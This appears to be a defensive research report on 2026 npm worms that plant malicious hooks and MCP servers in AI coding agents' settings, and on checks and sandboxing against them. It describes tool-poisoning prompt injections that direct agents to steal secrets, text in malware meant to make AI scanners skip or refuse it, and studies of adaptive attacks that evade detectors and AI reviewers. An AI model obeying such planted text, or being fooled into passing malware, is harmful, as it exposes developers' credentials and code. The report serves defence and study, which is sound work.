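Researchers at the security company Socket found a worm in February and named it SANDWORM_MODE. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) reports that it came in 19 npm packages whose names imitated popular tools, including Claude Code. The packages worked as users expected, but they also stole cryptocurrency keys within seconds of installation. They usually waited two to four days before searching more thoroughly, but on CI machines, which may exist for only a few minutes, they started that search immediately.

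In this second stage, the malware added a malicious MCP server to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor, Windsurf and other assistants. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026), each of the server's three harmless-looking tools contained a prompt injection that told the agent to read login keys and other secrets and save copies for the malware to collect. This is tool poisoning in which a worm installed the server, rather than a user who mistakenly trusted it.

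Since such a server starts with every session, SANDWORM_MODE was also using agent settings to keep a program running. Its main method of persistence was different, however. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* explains that the malware altered the template Git uses for new repositories, so that every repository the developer later created or copied would contain malicious Git hooks. (These are commands that Git runs at events such as a commit, and they are separate from an agent's hooks.)

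The claim for Mini Shai-Hulud is therefore too broad. It may have been the first worm to restart itself through an agent's session-start hook, but SANDWORM_MODE had already put a malicious program into agents' settings. Mini Shai-Hulud's hook didn't depend on the model following planted text. With SANDWORM_MODE, the agent would steal something only if the model followed that text, and it's unclear whether any agent on a victim's machine did so.

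SANDWORM_MODE also seems to have been unfinished. The Hacker News reports that, in the packages researchers found, its makers had switched off a feature that would erase the victim's home folder and another that would use a language model on the victim's machine to rewrite the malware and help it avoid detection.

### TanStack, 11 May 2026

Mini Shai-Hulud first targeted packages related to the software company SAP. Two weeks later it reached TanStack. Socket counts more than 12 million weekly downloads of TanStack's routing library for React, a system for building web pages. The attacker published packages through TanStack's own release workflow without stealing an npm token. TanStack's *Postmortem* lists the events in order, with times in UTC.

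On 10 May, the attacker copied the repository under a different name, which kept the copy out of ordinary searches. The next morning, the attacker opened a pull request, supposedly to simplify a build. GitHub normally makes a newcomer's automated checks wait for a maintainer's approval, and TanStack's main checks did wait. But a workflow that measured package sizes used a trigger that skips this approval. It downloaded the attacker's code and ran it in the context of the main project.

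At 11:29, the workflow saved 1.1 GB of tampered files in the project's build cache, under the key that the release workflow would look up. Two minutes later, the attacker changed the pull request to match the current code, so it appeared empty. The attacker then closed it and deleted the branch, but the files stayed in the cache.

Almost eight hours later, at 19:15, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the tampered files and ran the malware among them. TanStack used trusted publishing, an npm feature that gives an approved workflow a short-lived credential so that the project doesn't have to store a permanent one. The malware took the credential it needed from the runner's memory and sent infected packages directly to npm.

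The malware had broken the tests, so the workflow stopped before its own publishing step. Another merge a minute later started a second run, which ended the same way. Between 19:20 and 19:26, npm received 84 malicious package versions, two for each of 42 packages. Because they came from the approved workflow, they had valid provenance attestations.

The same method had threatened Cline, but this attack involved no language model on the victim's side. As at Cline, limited permissions on the first workflow did not protect the cache. TanStack says the attack had to chain three weaknesses, in the pull request trigger, the cache and the workflow's access to publishing credentials.

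Accounts of the last step differ. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* says the attacker published the packages with a stolen GitHub token, whereas TanStack says the malware obtained a fresh publishing credential during the run. TanStack's account is more convincing because it cites the identity that npm recorded for each release, and the vulnerability record reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) agrees with it. But TanStack wrote its account on the day of the attack and had not yet confirmed from the workflow's logs exactly how the files got into the cache.

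An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50, and TanStack had no alert of its own. It could not withdraw most of the packages because npm doesn't let maintainers remove versions that other packages depend on, so it had to mark them as unsafe and wait for npm's staff to act. TanStack admits it was lucky that the malware broke the tests, because otherwise the releases would have looked more normal and might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

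### What happened after TanStack

TanStack's account covers credential theft and package republishing, but not agent settings. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports that the malware could also add hooks to Claude Code and VS Code. It describes the malware's spread to packages from UiPath, Mistral AI, OpenSearch and Guardrails AI, some of them on PyPI.

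The way the malware started also changed. The packages in the SAP attack used a conventional install script, while the TanStack packages listed an extra dependency on GitHub that ran the malware when the package manager fetched it. The infected Mistral AI packages on npm used an install script again. A defender who searched for only one of these methods could have missed packages that used the other.

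According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, the security company Wiz found a program on developers' machines that checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked. If the owner had revoked it, the program could try to erase the home folder. The program shut down after 24 hours. Victims need to revoke stolen tokens quickly, but the risk of erasure is a strong reason to isolate the infected machine first and replace the credentials from another machine.

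### Miasma and Microsoft's repositories

Miasma, which SafeDep treats as a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, made more use of repositories. By 1 June, SafeDep was warning that it threatened 32 packages for Red Hat's cloud services. Four days later it reached Microsoft's Azure/durabletask repository.

StepSecurity reports in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* that a contributor's account that attackers had compromised earlier pushed one malicious commit there. Pires, Zi and colleagues report in *Miasma worm targets Microsoft, compromises 73 GitHub repositories* that it contained the malware, hooks for Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and a VS Code task. The victim did not have to install a package. The commit had an ordinary title about a code change and a false date in March 2020, which could have made it look old.

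Miasma also targeted more tools than the earlier versions. SafeDep counted seven kinds of configuration file that started the same program, including files used by package managers for three programming languages.

The figure of 73 infected Microsoft repositories is misleading. It appears in the headlines of both Pires and colleagues and Constantin (2026), *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*. StepSecurity says that GitHub disabled 73 repositories across four Microsoft organisations after the malicious commit to one of them. GitHub could have disabled many as a precaution, so the number measures the extent of its response rather than the worm's spread.

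### ChainDrop and the stolen maintainer account

On 4 August, attackers compromised packages belonging to the maintainer of keyv, a small library for storing data. Developers rarely choose such packages themselves and usually get them automatically with other packages. Elastic Security Labs counted more than 600 million downloads of keyv in the previous month.

Microsoft found evidence that the attackers got in with stolen maintainer credentials. They placed the malware throughout keyv's repository, and the worm then used npm tokens to infect other maintainers' packages. Elastic could distinguish the two stages because the same malicious file had one name in packages from keyv's repository and another in packages the worm altered later. Microsoft also found code that would let ChainDrop publish through a project's trusted workflow, as in the TanStack attack, instead of using npm tokens.

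The two-part spread helps explain why accounts differ. OffSeq's *Tracking Shai-Hulud* says the attacker used legitimate CI workflows to publish the poisoned packages, while Microsoft emphasises packages altered outside the source code. Both can be right if OffSeq's account describes the initial releases and Microsoft's describes most of the later ones.

The worm's hooks and editor tasks worked much as before. The larger change was how the malware found its operators. Earlier versions used fixed web addresses, which defenders could block, but ChainDrop looked up the current address in a record on the Ethereum blockchain. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, saw the attackers redirect the entire worm late on the first day with a single transaction, without having to change any copy of it, including those already in a repository's settings.

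ChainDrop searched for credentials to AI services, including Claude, Codex and Cursor. It also made its commits under the name "claude", with a message about updating configuration. The attacker in the TanStack case had used the same name, and TanStack says the identity was fabricated and had nothing to do with Anthropic. Such a name may not attract much attention in a project where agents commit code every day.

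### Tensorlake and testmetest

Two attacks in October developed different parts of this method. On 8 October, someone published an infected version of the npm package for Tensorlake, a platform that runs AI agents in isolated environments. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), researchers detected it about 11 minutes later. Isolating the agents gave no protection because developers install the package on their own machines before any agent starts work on the platform.

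Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) places the compromised SDK in the ChainDrop family. It had an install script, could republish a victim's packages and used the same blockchain technique. Mishcon de Reya reports that it stole AI development tools' configuration files. Stealing a settings file does not plant a hook in it, so the Tensorlake compromise is good evidence that the package cycle was still in use, but weaker evidence about persistence through agents.

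Agent settings had a clear role in testmetest, an npm worm that researchers at the software company JFrog described in late October. They found 42 infected GitHub repositories belonging to 11 legitimate owners, as reported in ilsoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda*. According to dasTECHNO's *npm-Wurm testmetest* (2026), the malware in those repositories can start through Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code.

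JFrog found real victims of the campaign, with signs of activity as early as July. SafeDep, which had examined the campaign first, thought it involved only accounts the attackers controlled. The infected repositories contained malicious files of about 13 MB, which GitHub's code search doesn't index, so a clean search result is poor evidence that a repository is safe. The files also seemed almost empty when JFrog's researchers requested them in the usual way. The researchers saw the contents only after reading the repositories' underlying Git data. They then checked the same owners' other repositories, which raised the total from 26 to 42.

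Some of the packages also ran their code through a build settings file during installation, without declaring an install script. A check that looked only for declared scripts would have missed them.

### Why the package counts differ

| Outbreak | Count | Who counted, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | More than 180 packages | Krebs on Security, 16 September 2025 |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | More than 500 packages | Snyk, looking back after the TanStack attack |
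| TanStack only | 84 versions of 42 packages | TanStack, 11 May 2026 |
| TanStack and the packages hit with it | 373 versions | Snyk, after 11 May 2026 |
| ChainDrop | More than 400 packages | Elastic Security Labs and Microsoft, August 2026 |
| ChainDrop | More than 1,300 packages | Aikido, 5 August 2026 |
| ChainDrop | 444 packages | The Register, 15 August 2026, cited by Heaton |
| testmetest | 18 packages | SafeDep, for 19 to 25 October 2026 |
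| testmetest | 25 package names, 82 versions | JFrog, late October 2026, cited by ilsoftware.it |

Some of these differences arise because early counts miss packages that the worm infects later, and because a single package can have several malicious versions. JFrog's total for testmetest also includes harmless releases that the attackers used as cover.

The gap between the ChainDrop counts is harder to explain. Aikido's much larger figure, reported in TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, came ten days before The Register's count of 444, so the worm's spread can't account for the difference. The two trackers may have defined an affected package differently. Until one of them explains the gap, "more than 400" is the safer figure, because Elastic and Microsoft both support it.

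These figures measure downloads, environments and repositories, not people. Heaton cites a figure of around two billion downloads a month for the packages hit by ChainDrop, but most of those downloads would have been of clean versions. Unit 42 directly observed the malware running in 10 environments and found 453 public repositories, under five accounts, that matched the worm's way of storing stolen data. Unit 42 can see only what its own products and searches detect, so the true number of victims is probably higher, but download totals don't show by how much.

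### How firmly can researchers name the attackers?

Researchers most often blame a criminal group called TeamPCP. Wiz attributes the TanStack wave to the group "with high confidence", and Snyk reports that StepSecurity does too. According to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*, Socket only suspects TeamPCP. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* reports that the group claimed responsibility for the attack. That claim agrees with the researchers' own conclusions, although criminals sometimes claim other people's work.

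Wiz connects the same group with several earlier compromises, including those of Aqua Security's Trivy scanner and Bitwarden, the password manager company. Snyk dates the Trivy attack to March 2026, after the hackerbot-claw account had attacked Trivy in February, so "the Trivy compromise" may refer to either attack. Wiz's list doesn't include LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. Other researchers have linked LiteLLM's compromise to TeamPCP, but Wiz's high confidence can't be extended to that case.

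Attribution is weaker for attacks before April and after May. Snyk notes that researchers did not attribute the two Shai-Hulud waves of 2025 to TeamPCP. SC Media reports that Socket could not determine whether SANDWORM_MODE came from Shai-Hulud's makers or an imitator.

After TanStack, similar code became much weaker evidence of who was behind an attack. Akamai reports that the worm's source code became public the day after the TanStack attack, so anyone could have adapted it. OffSeq links ChainDrop to TeamPCP, but Microsoft's classification of ChainDrop as a Mini Shai-Hulud variant doesn't identify its operators. The same caution applies to Tensorlake. Similar code is still useful to defenders because it indicates what the malware probably stole and where it may have left hooks.

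### Did the worms change the code that agents write?

The worms stole credentials, planted files that would restart them and altered packages that other people then installed. None of the analyses discussed here shows that a worm changed the code an agent wrote for its user. The nearest case is SANDWORM_MODE, whose MCP server put malicious text into the model's context, but that text was meant to steal secrets.

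Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was caught in the TanStack attack on 11 May and later hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. Mandiant found "no evidence of code tampering" in Grafana's public organisations or the production repositories delivered to its users. This is reassuring about Grafana, but it is little evidence about smaller projects that never commissioned an investigation.

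Because the worms ran at the start of every session, they could have written a line into the project's instruction file, much as NVIDIA's library did. Unit 42 found that ChainDrop could also run further code supplied by its operators, so researchers who studied the original malware might not have seen everything it did on a particular machine. Microsoft advises organisations to rebuild affected systems, and any software built on them, from trusted sources.

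## Which checks detect a compromised link?

Each check in common use confirms only a narrow fact about a package, plugin or settings file, such as that it hasn't changed since last week. An attack can succeed even when that fact is true, so none of these checks can show that the package, plugin or file is safe.

| Check | What it establishes | What it can't establish | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
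| Pinning | The file is identical to the one someone chose earlier | That the chosen file was safe | Disclosed vulnerability: in Plugin4Shell, agents did not confirm that they had received the pinned version |
| Provenance attestation | Which source repository and build system a package came from | That nobody interfered with the build | Real attack: 84 malicious TanStack versions had valid attestations |
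| Malware scanning | Whether code resembles known or suspicious code | That unfamiliar code is harmless | Real packages: npm's scan let through a known worm file |
| Human review | A visible change looks right to the reviewer | Anything about code the reviewer didn't see | Real attacks: worms altered published packages and left the source unchanged |
| AI review | A model reported no problem | That the model read or ran the code that matters | Laboratory: AI reviewers missed flaws planted during maintenance work |
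| The agent's refusal | The model recognised an attack this time | That it will recognise the next one | Laboratory: Claude Code installed a package whenever an issue title made it look routine |

### Pinning

Pinning is the simplest of these checks and the most reliable when software carries it out properly. But it does not detect a package that was already malicious when it was pinned.

Teams also tend to pin their application's dependencies but forget to pin the tools that build and test it. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* describes how attackers compromised Trivy, a vulnerability scanner, in March 2026. CI workflows that installed Trivy as a security check without pinning its version downloaded and ran the attackers' program. Zscaler counts LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, among the first major victims.

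### What a provenance attestation proves

A provenance attestation is a signed record of the source and build system from which a package came. For an npm package built on GitHub, the process has four steps:

1. The CI workflow obtains a short-lived token from GitHub that identifies the repository and the workflow.
2. The workflow presents the token to Sigstore, a public signing service, which accepts it as proof of identity.
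3. Sigstore's signature covers a statement that names the build system, repository, workflow and branch, and a public log records the signing.
4. A user's software can later verify the signature and compare those names with the ones it expects.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a project that sets graded standards for software builds, gives the most detailed account of what attestations do and don't prove in its May 2026 analysis of the TanStack attack. It explains that attestations work well against impostors. An attacker can register a package with a convincing name, but can't obtain an attestation that it came from the real project's repository. Attestations could also expose a release published directly with a stolen token, as in the Cline case, if the project normally supplies them and the user's software requires one.

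Neither protection applies if the attacker's code is already running inside the project's own build.

### Why "forged" is the wrong word

The TanStack malware reached the release workflow through the build cache and used the workflow's token to sign packages with Sigstore. The resulting attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch.

The attestations on the compromised TanStack packages were not forged, because their statements were true and the signing service had issued their signatures. SLSA describes them as indistinguishable from the attestations on genuine TanStack packages. A team that believes they were forged might look for a broken signature check or ask for stronger cryptography, but neither would have helped.

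Reports also disagree about which SLSA build level the attack defeated. Several said the packages had Build Level 3 attestations, and Zscaler calls the attack a Level 3 bypass. SLSA replies that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which requires a hosted build system and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires builds to be isolated, so that one build cannot plant false entries in another's cache, access the signing key or influence later builds. SLSA says the TanStack attack violated all three requirements.

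SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but its argument is sound. The Level 3 requirements name cache poisoning, and TanStack's workflows shared a cache. The attack showed that Level 2 is not enough against an intruder inside the build, but it did not test Level 3.

### Which stricter policy might have helped?

Software that installs packages can check for more than a valid signature. It can also check that the package came from the expected repository and workflow, but that would not have helped in this case because the package did come from them.

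A rule that accepted only Level 3 builds would have rejected the malicious packages. It would presumably also have rejected TanStack's genuine ones, which came from the same workflow, so users could have adopted it only after TanStack changed how it built its releases. According to SLSA, developers on GitHub can currently reach Level 3 only by using a shared workflow that someone else maintains. This leaves fewer places to attack, but users then have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

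SLSA also recommends source attestations, which record how a change entered the repository and whether it met the project's review rules. These would probably not have caught the TanStack attack either, since the reviewed source was clean and the malware came from the cache. They look more useful against a June 2026 attack in which someone took over a Red Hat engineer's GitHub account. According to Zscaler, the attacker added workflows in commits that belonged to no branch, which kept them out of normal review. The workflows then published 96 malicious versions of 32 packages, all with valid provenance. A policy requiring evidence of review might have stopped them.

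The easiest check that would have detected the TanStack attack is an alert whenever a failed workflow publishes something. Both of the runs that released malicious packages ended in failure, and SLSA estimates that monitoring for this could have detected the attack within minutes. But the runs failed only because the malware broke the project's tests, a mistake that a more careful attacker could avoid.

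In an independent rebuild, another organisation builds the package from the same source on its own machines and compares the result with the published version. The TanStack malware was never in the source, so a clean rebuild would have differed from the release. The comparison only works if the project's builds give identical results each time, and somebody has to pay for the second build. According to SLSA, few organisations can verify everything they depend on, so it suggests that trusted verifiers do the work once and publish a signed summary.

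### A known worm passes npm's scan

Malware scanners look for code that matches known malware or behaves suspiciously. A package with an install script can do damage before anyone has examined it, so the timing of the scan matters. In July 2026, GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* announced that npm, which GitHub owns, would scan each new package before anyone could install it. The scan typically takes about five minutes. The package may then be released, held for human review, or blocked.

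OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomed the change but pointed out that, with GitHub's existing technology, hundreds of malicious packages stayed available each day. Running the same scan earlier wouldn't stop malware that it didn't recognise.

The first well-documented failure involved a worm file that should have been easy to recognise because it had the same hash as one from an attack in May. Aikido Security found the file in four npm packages in September. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* reports that these packages passed npm's scan and appeared within an hour of each other, after a gap of 111 days. Shah's *Mini Shai-Hulud strikes again*, written for Aikido at the time of the May attack, describes how it hit Alibaba's @antv packages and planted backdoors in the settings of VS Code and Claude Code.

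Finding an identical file only requires comparing its hash with a list of known hashes. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido said, "That's the floor of what publish-time scanning is supposed to catch." npm had not responded to ITPro's request for comment when the article appeared, so it is unclear whether the scan didn't compare hashes, didn't run on these packages, or flagged them but let them through.

Eriksen's criticism is fair, but four packages are little evidence of how much malware the scan stops. GitHub gives no detection rate in its announcement and claims only that npm blocks "the malware we can detect". It gives no false alarm rate either, though it clearly expects false alarms. Publishers can appeal against a block, and developers of legitimate security tools, which often resemble malware, must declare what their packages do and why, though a declaration doesn't guarantee publication.

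Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. OSV's *MAL-2024-1019* (2024), an entry in a public vulnerability database, identified an npm package called eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 as malicious in February 2024. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the package was still available in December 2025 and had been downloaded 18,988 times.

Package scans can also miss the links that agents have added. Zscaler warns that package scanners and provenance tools don't examine a repository's editor and agent settings.

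### How often do people notice?

Human review can catch things that no scanner has a rule for, such as a delay that serves no purpose. But reviewers can check only what they see, and they may not see a change left out of an agent's summary or a package that an attacker altered after the build.

Many developers doubt that their reviews can keep up with coding agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who work with these agents. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, 55% had trouble with large changes or changes across several files, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep pace with the code agents produce. Only 56% of all respondents said they inspected diffs, and 20% said they logged or audited what the agent did. These answers are self-reported, and how hard developers find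 review may not reflect how well they do it.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on code written by people. This suggests that reviewers do scrutinize AI-generated code, although the extra rounds could also mean that the code was worse or harder to understand.

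The amount of human review varies widely between products. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), pull requests from GitHub's Copilot received an average of 3.6 human reviews, while those from Codex and another agent, Devin, typically received one or two quick ones. The study also found no type of security weakness that was more common in agents' pull requests overall than in people's, so reviewers can't concentrate on a typical agent mistake.

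None of these three studies planted a flaw and counted how many reviewers found it, so they can't supply a detection rate. A team that relies on human review probably hasn't measured its accuracy either. An easy way to start would be to add a few harmless test flaws to pull requests and count how many get through.

Reviewers can also intervene after the build. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes an option that requires a maintainer to approve a finished package before anyone can install it. A maintainer would have good reason to question a queued release they didn't start. But approval helps against malware in an expected release only if someone inspects the package itself.

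### How well do AI reviewers find planted flaws?

*CyberDual* (2026) tested AI reviewers more directly in laboratory experiments. One agent received real maintenance work on one of 14 open-source C and C++ libraries and tried to slip in a vulnerability. A second agent then reviewed the change and had to repair any defect it found. The reviewers were Claude Code, with either Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-6-Sol.

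To score the reviewers, a separate program ran the same test attack on the code without the vulnerability, on the altered code, and on the code after review. So a reviewer that wrote a sensible comment but left the vulnerability in place would get no credit. All three reviewers faced the same set of attacks, which the researchers had chosen beforehand.

The reviewers often missed attacks that imitated a genuine fix or resembled the project's real maintenance history. Sometimes they never read the planted lines, and sometimes they didn't run the changed code. The projects' own tests didn't help. Many of the surviving attacks looked like complete fixes but lacked the test that accompanied the genuine fix, so a missing test is a useful warning sign for human reviewers too.

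*CyberDual* also found that the reviewers failed in different ways, so a second reviewer built on a different model might catch some of what the first one misses, but it would also produce more comments to read. In *Human-AI Synergy*, projects adopted only 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents, a significantly lower share than for those made by people. Developers may reject a correct suggestion as too minor or too complicated, so this figure doesn't give a false alarm rate. But developers who reject about five suggestions in six may well stop reading them closely.

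A real attacker can also try again after a rejection. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (2026) studied this in the laboratory with an agent that revised its vulnerable code in response to the reviewer's objections. After each revision, another agent tested whether the vulnerability still worked. One of the study's recommendations is to compare a pull request's description with the final diff, because claims about security may not match what the code does. This check is most useful near the end of a long exchange, when a reviewer may be checking only whether the author addressed the latest comment.

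### Attacks on AI malware scanners

Some companies give suspicious packages to a language model, which can often explain obscure code better than a fixed rule. Attackers have begun trying to mislead these models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, covers TeamPCP, which Google calls UNC6780. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that Google found the group had put text in the comments of its malware to make AI-based security scanners fail or skip the malicious code. This was prompt injection in live malware, but Mitchell doesn't report how many scanners it fooled.

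Zscaler describes a similar attempt in 19 compromised Python packages that researchers found on 8 June. The planted text was meant to make a scanner report that the package was clean. Zscaler is cautious about who was responsible, because the worm's source code was already public. Coker quotes Google's prediction that the group's publicity and apparent success "will likely spur adversary emulation".

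A scanner can also fail by refusing to analyse a file. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) describes tests he ran for the software company JFrog on a worm sample containing text meant to make a model refuse by triggering its safety filters. Claude refused in every setup he tried. Gemini refused when a program queried it directly, but its chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model all reported both the malware and the planted text.

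This was one sample, and companies often adjust their safety filters, so the results don't rank the models as malware scanners. The more lasting problem is that the program around the model lets malware through if it treats a refusal as "nothing found". JFrog's Cohen and Zscaler both advise sending any file the model refuses to analyze for further examination. Cohen also points out that ordinary rules would have caught this package, which ran a large block of disguised code during installation although it supposedly contained only type definitions. Text written to manipulate a scanner is also suspicious in itself.

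The technique has spread beyond package worms. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reports that a second group planted text to interfere with AI-assisted analysis of a malicious script.

### Can injection detectors withstand attackers who adapt?

An injection detector checks text for planted instructions before the model acts on it. Detectors often do well on a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker can keep rewording an attack until it gets through. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

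*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' attempts to talk a model out of its own rules). Its adaptive attacks bypassed all the detectors it tested, even when several worked together. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) puts the success rates against the 12 defences at more than 90%, and cites an earlier study in which adaptive attacks beat eight defences against planted text more than half the time. According to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the methods used against the 12 included automated searches and people trying out new wording.

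Some developers report better results. *PIShield* (2025) reports that its detector, which examines a model's internal activity, missed few injections even when attacks were optimised against it. The study suggests that changes that hide an instruction from the detector may also make the model less likely to follow it. That is plausible, but the detector's designers also designed the attacks. Data Sentinel's developers had also reported that their detector missed almost no attacks in their own adaptive tests, before *The Attacker Moves Second* bypassed it. PIShield still needs adversarial testing by independent researchers.

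Test design can also make a detector look better than it is. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that many standard attacks use fixed tags or familiar phrases, which a detector can learn to recognise without getting better at identifying a text's purpose. The paper's own test starts with an existing attack and switches to less recognisable wording if that fails. As a last step, a language model rewrites the attack up to ten times to target the particular defence. The paper recommends making this kind of test standard.

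Detectors also raise false alarms. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) found that adaptive attacks reduced the detection rate of existing jailbreak detectors to nearly zero, while harmless prompts that looked malicious increased their false alarms. Those detectors examine user prompts, so the result may not apply exactly to text in a repository. But software projects are full of instructions to run or install something. Even if a detector wrongly flagged only 1% of files, a developer whose agent read 500 files in a day would get five false alarms.

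Despite these results, *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends detectors as a limited part of a wider defence, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Many of the attacks it tested also took substantial resources, and an outsider may not be able to query a company's private detector thousands of times. But an attacker who targets a widely available product can practise on a private copy first. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that the most robust defences use facts an attacker can't easily change, such as where text came from. Even those defences would have difficulty detecting an attack that only renames variables, because it contains no instruction to find.

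### The agent's own refusal

An agent's refusal is the last check before harm occurs, and sometimes the only one. Refusals stopped both of hackerbot-claw's attempts to take over a reviewing agent. Scanners and attestation checks would have had nothing to examine in those attempts.

A refusal normally applies only to one session. If the agent leaves the planted text in the repository, the next session starts with the same text and no record of the refusal. If an agent refuses 90% of the time and each session is independent, the chance that the attack works at least once in ten sessions, which a team of ten developers could run in a morning, is about 65%.

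Attackers can also retry when their own AI tools refuse. When the agent that played the attacker in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks* refused to continue, the researchers closed the session and started a new one with the same instructions.

A refusal is therefore most useful as an alert. If the agent's program records the refusal and reports which file caused it, someone can remove the text before the attacker gets another attempt in the next session.

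## How can a pipeline stop a compromise from spreading?

Every check misses some attacks, so a pipeline also needs limits on how far a missed attack can spread. A team can set these limits at several points, from the container where an agent works to the credential used to publish a release. A simple probability model helps compare them.

### A simple model

Suppose an attack has to pass several links to reach its target. Let q_i be the probability that it passes link i, given that it got that far. The route succeeds with probability

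P = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n

An attacker could get from opening an issue to publishing a compromised release in three steps, shown here with invented probabilities. An agent that sorts issues follows the text planted in the issue with probability 0.9. If it does, the attacker's code gets into a cache that the release workflow uses with probability 0.5. If the code gets in, the release workflow runs it and publishes the result with probability 0.2. The whole attack succeeds in 9% of attempts (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09).

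A second independent route with the same values raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 1 − 0.91², or about 17%. If the team cuts the last value from 0.2 to 0.02, perhaps by having a person approve each release, a single route succeeds only 0.9% of the time. Cutting the first value tenfold would help that route just as much, but a limit near the end often covers other routes to the same target. If the team makes the cut on only one route and leaves the other at 9%, the combined risk is still almost 10%.

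A low attack success rate per message may not be low enough, because a public project can't control how many hostile messages it receives. An attack that succeeds in 5% of exposures has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of succeeding at least once in 50. Even with the improved route, where the rate is 0.9%, the chance is about 36%.

These sums hold only if the routes are independent, and routes that share credentials are not. Suppose a project publishes nightly test versions and full releases, and each has a 9% chance of corruption. If the two are independent, the chance that both are corrupted is 0.81%. If one token can publish both, whoever steals it can corrupt both, so the chance is 9%. A shared token can also bypass a stricter control. In the Cline case, a maintainer had to approve full releases, but a nightly token could publish them without that approval.

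Real values depend on the attacker, the AI model and the project, so the mathematical model is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often a pipeline will fail.

### Isolated environments with limited network access

Isolation separates the agent from the rest of the developer's machine. Terok, an open-source environment built by Vyskočil and colleagues, is one published design. They expected a container to be enough but soon found that it left other routes open, so Terok treats the agent, the text it reads and the code it writes as untrusted, and adds three safeguards around the container.

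Each task runs in its own container, so a malicious package can't reach the developer's other files. A firewall blocks outgoing connections to destinations that aren't on the task's allowlist, and a desktop notification lets the user allow new ones. The agent sends its commits to a local copy of the repository, called the git gateway, and the user decides what to forward to the real one. A credential vault keeps keys outside the container, and a proxy adds them to outgoing requests that need them, so the agent never sees them. This includes the key for the agent's own language model, which a hijacked agent might otherwise leak.

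The vault protects a key from theft, but a hijacked agent could presumably still use the service through the proxy until the task ends. Similarly, the firewall doesn't stop data from leaving through an address the user has allowed. In the "Comment and Control" attacks, agents leaked secrets through GitHub, which their workflows had to contact. NVIDIA's attack on Codex didn't need a connection, since the altered code left in an ordinary pull request. Terok's gateway would have held that change for review, but the user would still have had to notice it. Vyskočil and colleagues admit that this review puts some of the burden back on the user and isn't easy, especially if the agent is hiding something.

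Developers also have to maintain the list of allowed addresses and answer notifications, but they can let the agent work for long periods without approving each command. Terok uses containers by default because they are lighter than virtual machines. It also offers small virtual machines as an experimental option for stronger isolation. The design does not cover attacks that escape the container.

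Vyskočil and colleagues don't report any tests of Terok against attacks, and the evidence that isolation works is mostly indirect. Most of the malware in the 2026 worms searched for credentials, and a container that holds none leaves little to steal. But isolation covers only what happens inside the container. Tensorlake's customers ran agents in isolation and still installed the infected package on their own machines.

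### Instruction and settings files the agent can't change alone

If these files are protected, a malicious package or a misled agent may still do harm during its own task, but it can't leave an instruction or a hook for later sessions. Something outside the agent's control has to enforce the protection, because a malicious program running under the developer's account can usually undo a read-only setting applied from that account.

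A local rule doesn't stop a malicious file that arrives from a colleague's account, as with the Miasma worm, so the shared repository needs its own protection. GitHub can require approval from named people before merging changes to chosen files. daily.dev's *GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning is eating open source* recommends this for a project's workflow folder and advises teams to treat agents' configuration files as executable code. The same approval requirement could cover AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and the folders that hold hooks and MCP settings.

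The drawback is an extra review whenever someone changes these files, even when the change is a useful one that an agent suggested. Teams rarely need to change hooks, so reviewing them adds little work. Instruction files change more often, and a reviewer who sees many harmless edits may stop reading them closely.

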